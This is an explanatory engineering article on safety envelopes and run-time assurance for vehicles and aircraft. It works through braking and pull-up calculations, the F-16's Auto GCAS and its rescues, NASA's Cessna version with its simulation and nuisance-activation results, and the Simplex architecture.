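# Control-theoretic safety envelopes as specifications for autonomous vehicles

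## What a safety envelope is

A safety envelope is the set of states from which a vehicle can still avoid a crash. Engineers compute it from the vehicle's physics, including its speed, how hard it can brake or turn, and its distance from an obstacle, and use it to limit what the vehicle may do. If the vehicle goes far enough outside the envelope, it will crash no matter what its driver, pilot or computer does next, though the crash may still be seconds away.

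The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics concerned with steering systems that change over time. Its central theorem dates from 1942, but most of its applications are recent. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) list applications to road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and manipulator arms. They attribute the growing interest partly to controllers, including machine-learned ones, that have become too complex for older methods of checking software. An envelope is simpler to check than such a controller.

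### Specification, state and dynamics

A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do, and verification checks whether the system meets it. A safety envelope is a simple specification that requires the vehicle's state to stay within a given set. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification ("Did we build the system right?") from validation, which asks whether engineers built the right system. A car can pass verification even if its specification was badly chosen.

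*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces this use of "safety" to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for computer programs. A safety property, such as staying inside a set, requires that bad things never happen, while a liveness property, such as reaching a destination, requires that good things eventually happen. A safety envelope is only a safety property, so a car that stays parked in its garage satisfies it.

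To compute an envelope, an engineer needs a model with three ingredients. The state x is the list of numbers, such as position and speed, from which the model predicts what the vehicle does next. The dynamics are the equations that say how the state changes under a given control input u:

ẋ = F(x, u)

where the dot stands for the rate of change over time. The control limits are the set U of inputs that the machine can actually deliver, since brakes and engines have a maximum. For a car on a straight road the state can be as small as two numbers, position and speed. Speed is the rate of change of position, and the input u is the rate of change of speed. Such a model leaves out nearly everything about a car, and for the question of whether it hits a wall straight ahead that is often good enough.

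### A car driving at a wall

If the harm to avoid is a car hitting a wall, the failure set contains the states in which the car touches the wall or has gone through it, and the constraint set contains all other states. A car in the constraint set has not crashed yet, but a crash may already be unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which is still in the constraint set although nothing can stop it from hitting the wall. Requiring the controller to avoid the failure set at each step is therefore not enough, because, as *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out, the controller may reach a step at which no available action avoids it. The safe set is the part of the constraint set in which a suitable controller can keep the car for all future time.

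The stopping distance gives its boundary. Suppose the car travels at speed v and full braking slows it at a constant rate a. It stops after v/a seconds. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero, so its average speed on the way is v/2, and it covers

(v/a) × (v/2) = v²/2a.

A car braking hard on dry asphalt can reasonably be assumed to decelerate at 8 m/s². At that rate, it needs 400/16 = 25 m to stop from 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 900/16, or about 56 m, to stop from 30 m/s (108 km/h). The distance more than doubles when the speed rises by half because stopping distance is proportional to the square of speed. A car 40 m from the wall can therefore stop in time at 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s, so its position alone does not determine whether it is safe. Even with its brakes fully on, the faster car hits the wall at about 16 m/s.

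Hobbs and colleagues write the same boundary in a normalised form. They put the wall at position zero and the car at a negative position x₁, call its speed towards the wall x₂, and choose units in which the strongest braking equals 1. The distance to the wall is then −x₁ and the stopping distance is x₂²/2, so the car can stop in time when −x₁ ≥ x₂²/2. Doubling both sides and collecting the terms gives the function

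h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂²  (for x₂ > 0).

h(x) is zero or positive where the car can still stop and negative where it cannot. For a car that is standing still or backing away (x₂ ≤ 0), speed no longer matters and h(x) = −x₁. In the road example, with 8 m as the unit of length and 1 s as the unit of time, a car 25 m away at 20 m/s has x₁ = −3.125 and x₂ = 2.5, so h(x) = 6.25 − 6.25 = 0, which is exactly on the boundary.

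### Forward invariance and the viability kernel

A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. In symbols, for a set S,

x(t₀) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀.

Forward invariance depends on both the car and its driver. The set where h(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant if the driver brakes in time, but not if the driver holds the accelerator down. To describe the car alone, control theorists use control invariance. A set is control invariant if some input within the control limits would keep the state inside it.

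Many control-invariant sets fit inside the constraint set. For example, the states in which the car is parked short of the wall form one, but it is impractical as a limit because it doesn't let the car move. The largest such set is the viability kernel, a term from Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory. For the car, the kernel is exactly the set where h(x) ≥ 0, since no permitted input stops the car sooner than full braking. The concept is also used outside vehicle control. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) applies it to an epidemic under a limit on intensive care.

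Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the same braking example for a robot and calls the kernel the maximal safe set, S*. Every safe set S then obeys

S ⊆ S* ⊆ C,

with C for the constraint set. The states in C but outside S* are the inevitable collisions, those that have not happened yet. An engineer may use any safe set as an envelope, including one much smaller than the kernel. The price of a small one is that it forbids states from which the vehicle could have recovered.

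### Nagumo's boundary condition

Forward invariance is a claim about all future time, and nobody can follow every possible trajectory for ever. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed in 1942 that a check at the boundary is enough. A state that changes continuously can leave a set only by crossing its edge. If, at every point of the edge, the state is moving inwards or along the edge, it never gets out. For a set S of all states with h(x) ≥ 0, and with the usual smoothness assumptions on the dynamics, the condition in symbols is

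S is forward invariant if and only if ḣ(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. Ames and colleagues also require that the slope of h not be zero anywhere on the boundary. Without this requirement, a system can satisfy the inequality and still leave the set. For example, if h(x) = −x², the set contains only x = 0. If x grows at a steady rate, then ḣ = −2xẋ = 0 at that point, so the inequality holds, but the system leaves the set immediately.

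For the car, the calculation takes one line. Since ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u,

ḣ = −2x₂ − 2x₂u = −2x₂(1 + u).

The car is approaching, so x₂ is positive, and ḣ can be zero or more only if u ≤ −1. The control limits rule out anything below −1. On the boundary, then, exactly one input remains, full braking, and under it ḣ = 0: the car follows the boundary down to a halt just at the wall. Anywhere inside the boundary, the condition leaves the driver free to do as he likes, up to the last moment. (Control barrier functions, a much later development, make the restriction set in gradually.)

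Nagumo wrote in German and called a forward-invariant set a "majorant to the right". Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated the paper into English for control engineers in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. According to Ames and colleagues, other mathematicians had independently rediscovered the result, including Bony and Brezis around 1970. Modern texts often state the result using the tangent cone, which *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) describes roughly as the directions that point from a given state into the set or along its edge. This version also covers sets with corners, where a single smooth h may not exist.

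### Formula or simulation

The car's h(x) describes an explicit safe set. Someone worked out the formula beforehand, so on the road the computer only has to insert the position and speed and check the sign. This takes little computation, but explicit sets are hard to find. Hobbs and colleagues note that the methods for finding them work poorly on systems with many variables and may produce sets far smaller than the kernel.

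An implicit safe set needs no such formula. The designer picks a backup controller, a simple and trusted one such as "brake fully", and the onboard computer simulates it forward from the present state. The state counts as safe if the simulated vehicle stays in the constraint set for T seconds and ends in a backup set C_b, a small set that engineers already know to be safe. With b(t, x) for the state that the backup controller reaches t seconds after starting from x,

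S = {x : b(t, x) ∈ C for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and b(T, x) ∈ C_b}.

The backup set lets designers draw a conclusion about all future time from a few seconds of simulation. For a car, the set can consist of states in which the car is stopped in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers use loiter circles, and spacecraft designers use safe orbits.

An implicit set is only as large as its backup controller allows. Hobbs and colleagues work out a case with a vehicle that moves at constant speed, cannot stop and can only turn, its tightest circle having a radius of 1. The backup controller always turns hard to the same side, say the left. If x₁ is the distance from a wall and x₂ the heading, with zero pointing straight away from the wall, a state is safe under this manoeuvre when

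x₁ − sin(x₂) − 1 ≥ 0.

The vehicle needs a distance of 1 when it is heading straight at the wall. It needs 2 when it is running parallel to the wall with the wall on its left, because the manoeuvre first takes it towards the wall. A right turn from that position would need no room. The implicit set excludes some recoverable states because the designer allowed for only one manoeuvre.

Simulation is easier to adapt when surroundings change, because it needs only new parameters, while an explicit set would have to be derived again. However, the computer checks only a finite number of points along the path, so the vehicle could in principle leave the constraint set between two of them. Prediction errors can also grow with the length of the manoeuvre. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system nonetheless works by predicting the recovery it would fly.

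### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance means monitoring an unverified controller during operation and overriding it when it would take the system out of the safe set. The main controller, which may be a person, requests an input. A monitor checks the request against the safe set and either lets it through or replaces it. In the simplest version, the backup controller supplies the replacement. Designs differ in their rules for switching to the backup controller and back.

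A vehicle that starts in the safe set stays in it. At each time step, the monitor computes the state the requested input would lead to at the next step. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor lets the request through, and the vehicle stays inside. If it is not, the backup controller acts, and the vehicle stays inside because the safe set is forward invariant under that controller. In both cases the vehicle begins the next step in the safe set, so the same reasoning applies to every later step.

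The proof holds for any request, however the main controller arrived at it, so it applies equally to a student driver, a page of hand-written code and a large neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that safety verification therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This avoids considerable work in a field like commercial aviation, where the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure is one in a billion flight hours.

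But the proof must now cover the monitor, the backup controller and the sensors that supply the state, instead of the main controller. The guarantee also covers only safety. If the main controller keeps steering toward the wall, the car will keep stopping in front of it. Hobbs and colleagues present run-time assurance as a way to supplement some confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

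### The chosen failure set and the assumed model

People must decide what counts as failure before physics can determine the boundary of the safe set. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which develops a safety filter for motor racing, takes the failure set and the control limits as given, and the largest safe set follows from them and the dynamics. In another example from Hobbs and colleagues, two aircraft fly in formation and must never come within 30 m of each other. Someone chose that distance, and choosing 50 m would give the same two aircraft a different envelope. If the car's designers count anything closer than 2 m to the wall as failure, the boundary at 20 m/s moves from 25 m to 27 m. Verification cannot show that 2 m was the wrong choice, because it starts from that choice.

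The proof also holds only for the model. Hobbs and colleagues write that the guarantees are invalid if a real system departs significantly from the model's equations. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at 4 m/s² instead of the model's 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car now needs 50 m to stop. At 25 m from the wall, the formula still gives h = 0, which is just barely safe, but the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s with its brakes fully on. A delay has a similar effect. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 m before it starts to slow, and the two-number model doesn't include that delay.

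Engineers can build some of this uncertainty into the model. They add a disturbance that may take any value within stated bounds and require the set to stay invariant whatever values it takes. Derajić treats this as a game between the controller and an adversary who tries to cause a collision. The safe set shrinks as the bounds widen. A designer who allows for any braking rate between 4 and 8 m/s² must plan for 4 and therefore require 50 m at 20 m/s, even on dry roads. On ice, at perhaps 1 m/s², the car would need 200 m, so even this envelope would let it come far too close.

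## Ground collision avoidance on the F-16 and on light aircraft

An aircraft diving at the ground is like a car driving at a wall, except that it escapes by pulling up instead of stopping. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts whether a pull-up would still clear the terrain. Just before it would be too late to pull up, the system takes control, flies the pull-up and hands control back to the pilot. The US Air Force has used Auto GCAS on the F-16 since 2014, and it was added to the F-35 in 2019. It is a run-time assurance system in which the pilot is the main controller and the automatic pull-up is the backup controller.

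### Why warnings failed

Accident investigators call it "controlled flight into terrain" when a working aircraft flies into the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) attributes 25 percent of the US Air Force fighters destroyed over the previous forty years to such crashes. They were also the leading cause of death in those aircraft. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to them on its *Auto GCAS* page.

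The Air Force had already fitted the F-16 with several visual and audible warning systems. A warning must come early enough for the pilot to notice it, react and pull up. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a warning timed that early also goes off when nothing is wrong, and Griffin and colleagues report that pilots learned to ignore it. Some pilots missed warnings they needed because they were too busy, focused on something else or spatially disoriented. Others had passed out because the acceleration in a tight turn drains blood from the brain. Extra training did not reduce the crashes, and neither total nor recent flying experience predicted them.

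A computer reacts almost instantly, so it can wait until the pilot could no longer avoid the crash, and then recover the aircraft itself. In principle, waiting this long also eliminates nuisance activations, because the system never interrupts a manoeuvre the pilot could have completed safely. How closely a real system approaches this ideal depends on how accurately it predicts the recovery.

### From a test aircraft to the fleet

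The first version flew in the mid-1980s on an experimental F-16, to protect it if a test of automated attack manoeuvres went wrong. It relied on a radar altimeter, which measures height straight down, so it could not detect a hillside ahead. In 1992 the engineers switched to a digital terrain map, which let the computer look up the ground in any direction using the aircraft's position and velocity from satellite navigation. A joint American and Swedish programme demonstrated the system on an ordinary F-16 in 1998, but Griffin and colleagues write that the hardware was too expensive for the fleet.

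Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* adds another reason for the delay. The Air Force had halted the programme based on accident data, and in 2003 it asked Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, to review the work. Mapes found that the earlier study had counted accidents without dividing by hours flown, so it gave no accident rate. He rechecked the accident reports and obtained the flying hours. He concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. He estimated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 in replacement aircraft.

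In the same year, the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed forces to halve their fatal aircraft accidents. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, recounts that the council set up in response decided training had achieved all it could and further reductions needed a technical solution. The hardware obstacle was also disappearing, because upgrades the Air Force made to its F-16s for other reasons between 2000 and 2005 let the newer ones run Auto GCAS as software alone.

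A development programme from 2007 to 2010 updated the 1998 design. According to Airman Magazine, its testing covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* puts the first installations in 2013, and the system entered service in late 2014. It was transferred to the F-35 in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

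### Three ranked requirements

The designers derived everything else from three requirements, in this order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not cause an accident, lose control of the aircraft or exceed what the aircraft and pilot can withstand.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, fight, attack ground targets and hold close formation without interruption.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

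When two requirements conflict, the higher-priority one takes precedence. If preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, the system must deactivate, even though the aircraft might then crash.

The system's purpose comes last because the Air Force had already seen pilots tune out or switch off warnings that got in the way. An automatic system would prevent no crashes if pilots switched it off. Auto GCAS has a pilot override, so its protection also depends on pilots being willing to let it act.

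The drawback of this ranking is clearest during landing. Griffin and colleagues report that the system can prevent every type of F-16 ground collision on record in which the landing gear was up, but their claim does not cover crashes with the gear down. A pilot who lowers the gear usually intends to land a few minutes later, so a system that only detects predicted ground contact would activate on every approach. Keeping the system inactive while the gear is down prevents these activations, but it also leaves a disoriented pilot on a night approach without automatic help.

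### How the algorithm works

Auto GCAS first predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery from its current speed and attitude. The computer repeats this prediction many times during a flight. In every recovery, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g, which means the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight.

Meanwhile the computer scans the terrain map. It selects an area ahead of the aircraft, normally shaped like a fan with the narrow end at the nose, and discards the rest of the map. When the aircraft turns, the fan bends in the same direction. The aircraft could come out of a steep dive in any direction, so in that case the computer uses an octagon instead. It then divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each strip. This reduces the three-dimensional terrain to a two-dimensional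 profile of heights at increasing distances ahead.

Finally, the computer compares the predicted path with the terrain profile. If any part of the path touches the terrain, the computer triggers a recovery, and the flight control system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, control returns to the pilot.

Together these steps define an implicit safe set, with the 5 g recovery as the backup manoeuvre. The set is smaller than it could be because the system keeps only the highest point in each strip, which treats a peak off to one side as if it were directly ahead. The fixed manoeuvre shrinks the set further by excluding turns and pulls harder than 5 g. Both simplifications can make the system activate earlier than necessary, but they also make computation and testing easier.

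Few parts of the system have to meet the strictest standard. Griffin and colleagues explain that the software that flies the recovery must run on redundant flight control computers, because a fault there could crash the aircraft. The map and the prediction software can run on ordinary equipment. Monitors inside the flight controls check whether these other parts are working well enough for a safe recovery. If they are not, the first requirement overrides the third and the system does nothing.

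This division also let engineers add Auto GCAS to older F-16s, about 1,400 worldwide, whose analogue flight controls had no software to modify. The engineers put digital processors into spare slots and added the processors' commands to the pilot's stick and pedal signals. The analogue circuits that keep the aircraft stable were unchanged, so the engineers did not have to recertify them. Lockheed Martin reports that flight tests on one such model, the Block 30, are complete.

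### The rescue of May 2016

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. His instructor ordered him by radio to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, and a recorded voice said "altitude" just above 11,000 feet. At about the time of the instructor's third order, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

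A short calculation shows how much room such a recovery needs. Suppose the aircraft dives at an angle γ below the horizon, keeps a constant speed V and pulls up at n times the acceleration of gravity, g. Part of the lift, cos γ times the weight, only balances gravity across the flight path. The rest bends the path upwards, so the dive angle shrinks at the rate g(n − cos γ)/V. Meanwhile the aircraft loses height at the rate V sin γ. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the height lost per unit of angle, and adding this up until the aircraft is level gives

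Δh = (V²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)).

As with a car's stopping distance, the room needed grows with the square of the speed.

For the Arizona dive, the reported altitudes imply an average descent rate of more than 274 m/s. A speed of 335 m/s at a dive angle of 55° gives about this rate and is used here for illustration. V²/g is then about 11,440 m. With n = 5, the logarithm is ln(4.426/4), or about 0.101, and the aircraft loses about 1,160 m of height in the pull-up. It also has to roll level first, and loses about 275 m more for each second of rolling.

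With one second of rolling, the total is about 1,435 m, or 4,700 feet. Airman Magazine reports that the jet descended to just under 4,400 feet. If the recovery began between 8,000 and 9,000 feet, the aircraft lost about 3,600 to 4,600 feet, which roughly agrees with the calculation. This is only a rough check, because the altitudes are rounded and the formula assumes a constant speed and a 5 g pull that starts instantly. According to Lockheed Martin, the student also woke up during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

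In the same dive, a conscious pilot who took two seconds to react would lose another 550 m before starting to recover, so a warning would have to sound at least 550 m above the height where the automatic recovery starts. A pull-up at 9 g, close to what the student had been pulling in the turn, would need only about 590 m, compared with 1,160 m for the fixed manoeuvre. A pilot who deliberately left the pull-up that late could survive, but Auto GCAS would have taken over first.

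### Credited rescues and wider use

Counts of Auto GCAS rescues come largely from the organizations that built the system. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Jackman (2016) noted in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* that the Arizona case was the fourth confirmed rescue. At about that time, the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. By either count, it has already saved more lives than expected.

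Crediting the system with a rescue means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. In the Arizona case, the instructor learned only from the cockpit recording whether the system or the student had recovered the jet. The judgement was fairly safe because the student was unconscious in a steep dive and had little chance of recovering without the system. It would be harder to make for a pilot who was awake and might have pulled up a moment later.

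Accident figures offer a partial check. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) reports that the Air Force recorded 34 F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, or about 1.8 a year. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 source that credits the system with saving 11 pilots and reports no such crash in any aircraft that carried it. Eleven pilots between late 2014 and 2021 is a little under two a year, about what the earlier deaths would suggest. But these counts don't account for flying hours, an omission Mapes had objected to in 2003. The size of the fleet and the amount of flying may have changed between the two periods, so the figures can't be read as before-and-after accident rates.

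The record has nonetheless persuaded other air forces. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for the Israeli Air Force, with installation about to start. The US Navy, whose F/A-18 Super Hornets already had a system that warned of terrain, took longer. Defense Daily reported that the programme's manager, Captain David Kindley, had orders to pursue an automatic system after a House committee demanded one in its defence bill for 2019. Kindley said that installing it would be easy but testing it could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground".

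In October 2024 an EA-18G Growler, the electronic-warfare version of the Super Hornet, crashed into terrain near Mount Rainier, killing its crew of two. The Navy calls Auto GCAS a critical safety enhancement in budget documents quoted by Aviation Week. In its fiscal 2026 request, it argued that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* has since reported that the Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers. The Marine Corps scheduled a related system for its older Hornets from early 2026, according to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025).

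### More than one way out

The F-16's single manoeuvre suits an aircraft that can pull 5 g. Transport aircraft cannot climb away from a mountain so abruptly, and turning may be their only escape. Trombetta therefore tested algorithms that predict three or five escape paths at once. A state is safe if at least one path clears the terrain, so the safe set is the union of the sets for each manoeuvre, and adding a path cannot shrink it.

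The algorithm does not intervene as long as any path remains clear. When all of them lead into terrain, it chooses the path with the longest time to collision. A safety margin ensures that it acts early enough for the aircraft to escape.

Trombetta's team at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew both versions on a Learjet in a project called Have ESCAPE. To avoid the difficulty that Kindley raised, they used simulated terrain. The aircraft flew real escape manoeuvres while the computer checked them against mountains from a digital map. The team then compared the flights with the mathematically optimal solution, which avoids the terrain with the least control effort. That solution takes too long to compute in flight, but the comparison showed how far the simple paths were from optimal.

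Trombetta concluded that three paths are acceptable if all three include a climb. The tests also showed that when the path is chosen in advance, an aircraft that drifts off its predicted path may meet ground that the original check did not cover. He therefore recommended that the computer keep checking the terrain during the escape. He also asked for more precise control of the climb angle and for manoeuvres that adapt to the aircraft's state at the start of the escape.

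### NASA's version for light aircraft

Small private aircraft crash far more often than airliners, and many of those crashes are flights into the ground. In the United States, accidents in general aviation, which covers most private and training flights, killed 414 people in 2019. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that automatic ground collision avoidance could save about 110 lives a year if every general aviation aircraft had it. EAA (2018) reported that NASA engineer Mark Skoog, who had worked on the F-16 system, led an early adaptation for light aircraft that concentrated on warning the pilot. A later version, part of a NASA safety software package called EVAA, can command an autopilot.

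The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored an evaluation of this version at the University of Tulsa. Hook and colleagues used the Cessna 172, a common four-seat trainer, to study how often the system prevents a crash and how often it activates on flights that don't need it. Because the aircraft flies slowly, the software considers three recoveries: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It activates when it predicts that the last remaining option will come within 50 feet of the terrain, and then flies that option.

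#### Protection in simulation

For the protection test, the researchers generated 64,493 random starting states over a part of southern California with both desert and mountains. They varied the position, speed, bank angle, rate of descent and wind. They discarded any start at which the system was already active, because it had no chance to prevent that situation. In each run, one autopilot steered the simulated Cessna towards the ground, and if the system triggered, a second autopilot flew the recovery. The researchers then compared the flight path with a separate, more detailed terrain map and counted a crash whenever the path touched the ground.

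The system triggered in 49,804 runs, and the aircraft hit the ground in 771 of them, a protection rate of 98.45 percent. Many of the crashes happened in the mountains and at speeds near the stall, where a Cessna has little power left to climb. Recoveries to the left had the lowest protection rate, at 96.61 percent, against 98.78 percent to the right. The researchers had already found that the software's predictions were less accurate for left turns, and they suspect this explains the difference.

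The 98.45 percent is a share of the runs in which the system triggered, and it depends on the starting states. The researchers say they chose the ranges for these states "arbitrarily and pragmatically". Pilots in real trouble might be flying slower, lower or in worse weather than in the average run. Every simulated aircraft also carried one pilot and the same amount of fuel, although separate tests had shown that the predictions were less accurate for heavily loaded aircraft. The result shows that the method works over a wide range of conditions, but it is not an estimate of the share of real accidents the system would prevent.

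#### Unneeded activations on recorded flights

To measure nuisance activations, the researchers ran the collision avoidance software on recorded flights of Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles County from January to April 2021. Most aircraft broadcast their position and velocity about once a second through a system called ADS-B, and anyone with a receiver can record the signals. The broadcasts don't include the bank angle, which the prediction needs, so the researchers calculated it from how each aircraft turned. They also filled in the gaps between signals.

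The data covered 8,241 flight segments and about 3,377 hours. The software would have activated at least once in 34.05 percent of the segments and 6,757 times in total, an average of twice per flying hour. None of these flights ended in a collision. The researchers judged a few activations justified, for example when a pilot practised emergency landings away from any runway, but classed most as nuisances.

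Most of the activations happened near runways. The software already included rectangles around U.S. runways inside which it does not activate. In a test on the flights from March 2021, these rectangles cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819 and raised the share of segments without any activations from 40 to 66 percent. But an aircraft on final approach is low before it reaches the rectangle, so many of the remaining activations came just outside it. Student pilots practicing repeated landings and takeoffs could trigger the system on circuit after circuit. An automatic pull-up near the runway could be dangerous because the aircraft is low and slow.

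Errors in the data probably account for some of the activations counted. Satellite positions sometimes placed an aircraft beside the runway when it was actually on the runway, and in less than 1 percent of cases the recorded altitude suddenly fell to almost zero. The calculated bank angles are also less reliable than measurements from the aircraft's own instruments. These errors make the exact count uncertain, but they do not explain why the activations were concentrated on approach and take-off, where one would expect a low-altitude trigger to misfire.

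#### Why the fighter's solution does not carry over

On the F-16, lowered landing gear is a simple signal that the pilot is about to land. The simulated Cessna 172P has fixed landing gear, so its software has to infer from the map whether the pilot intends to land, and the rectangles are a poor way to do this.

The difficulty is in defining the failure set. Contact with the ground is a good definition of a crash for a fighter with its gear up, but a Cessna also touches the ground at the end of every successful flight. A landing differs from a crash in where the aircraft touches down, how fast it descends and whether it is lined up with a runway, so the designers have to include these distinctions in the failure set.

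Hook and colleagues describe a trade-off between protection and nuisance activations in any such system and conclude that this one favours protection. Most simulated recoveries cleared the ground by more than the required 50 feet, so the system could often have activated later. A smaller margin would delay activations in open country but lead to more crashes when the prediction is wrong. It would help less during landings, because the aircraft has to descend through any margin to reach the runway. The researchers suggest disabling the system within a set distance of an airstrip, which would remove many false alarms but also the protection against real crashes on approach.

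NASA's software also has different priorities from the fighter's. Human safety comes first, then preventing property damage, then completing the mission, whereas the F-16's designers placed the pilot's mission above preventing a collision. Under the F-16's priorities, a system that would interrupt a third of ordinary flights fails the second requirement, regardless of its 98.45 percent protection rate.

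## The Simplex architecture and its recovery region

The Simplex architecture takes over from control software much as Auto GCAS takes over from a pilot who is about to crash. Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed it in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It pairs a control program too complicated to verify with a simple one that engineers have verified, and it switches to the simple program while that program can still keep the system safe. The states from which the simple program can do this form the recovery region. Auto GCAS simulates its recovery in flight, whereas the early Simplex designs relied on a formula that engineers worked out beforehand.

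### The upgrade problem

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, start with an anecdote about a factory. Its research department had found a way to improve product yield and quality that needed only minor software modifications. But the technician who wrote the software had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager refused to try again. Operators of military systems were similarly reluctant to put new technology into equipment that worked.

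The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. This guards against a broken computer but not a design error, which every copy shares. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers install a new program on one computer out of three, the two old copies outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they install it on two, the new program wins every vote, and a bug in it makes the system fail.

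The Simplex architecture uses analytic redundancy, which allows two programs to produce different outputs as long as both satisfy the same requirements. An airliner's oxygen masks don't work as well as its pressurised cabin, for example, but either will keep the passengers alive. In the same way, a backup controller can be slower and less accurate than the program it protects against, provided it keeps the system out of the failure set.

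*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the idea to a machine that deposits thin films on semiconductors. Engineers could introduce new control software while the machine was running.

### Why the backup should be simple

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha questioned the common belief that diverse software is more robust. Writing several versions of a program takes effort that developers could have spent on one. The course slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's, use the standard reliability function R(t) = e^(−λt), the probability that a program with failure rate λ runs for a time t without failing. If λ equals the program's complexity divided by the effort spent on it, a single program with a complexity of 1 and an effort of 10 has a probability of e^(−0.1), or 90.5 percent, of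 running for one unit of time without failing.

If three teams each get a third of that effort, each of their programs survives with probability e^(−0.3), or 74.1 percent. A majority vote among the three then works 83.3 percent of the time, even if their failures are independent. If the developers instead spend half the effort on the full program and half on a backup a tenth as complex, the backup survives with probability e^(−0.02), or 98.0 percent. With ten times the total effort, the vote works 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 99.0 percent for the single program and 99.8 percent for the simple backup. These figures are only illustrative, and they assume the system always switches to the backup when it should.

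Sorting a list is a simple case. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order and has the same items. If the check fails, a slow but verified program sorts the original list, so the final result is correct whatever the fast program does. A vehicle cannot return to its original state after a bad command, so its backup has to recover from wherever the vehicle is now. Sha calls this forward recovery, and it is the reason Simplex needs a recovery region.

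### The switching rule

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a backup controller and a decision module that chooses between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, writes that this combines the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. The module can use the same one-step check as other run-time assurance systems, with the recovery region as the safe set. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard et al., 2021) applies this check to a spacecraft that must obey speed limits while docking. A more cautious rule is to switch to the backup controller whenever any command within the control limits could take the vehicle out of the region before the next decision, regardless of the actual command.

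Both rules depend on timing. If a faulty new program took up the whole processor, the backup's commands would arrive late or not at all. Sha and colleagues therefore used rate-monotonic scheduling, which gives higher priority to tasks that repeat more often. It guarantees that every task meets its deadline if the total processor load stays below a threshold, which is about 78 percent for three independent tasks.

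### A Lyapunov function for the backup

To find a recovery region, engineers look for a Lyapunov function. It assigns each state x a number V(x), which is zero at the state the backup controller aims for and positive everywhere else. V never rises under the backup controller. The set of states with V(x) ≤ c is therefore forward invariant for any c, because the system could leave it only if V rose. This is Nagumo's condition with h = c − V.

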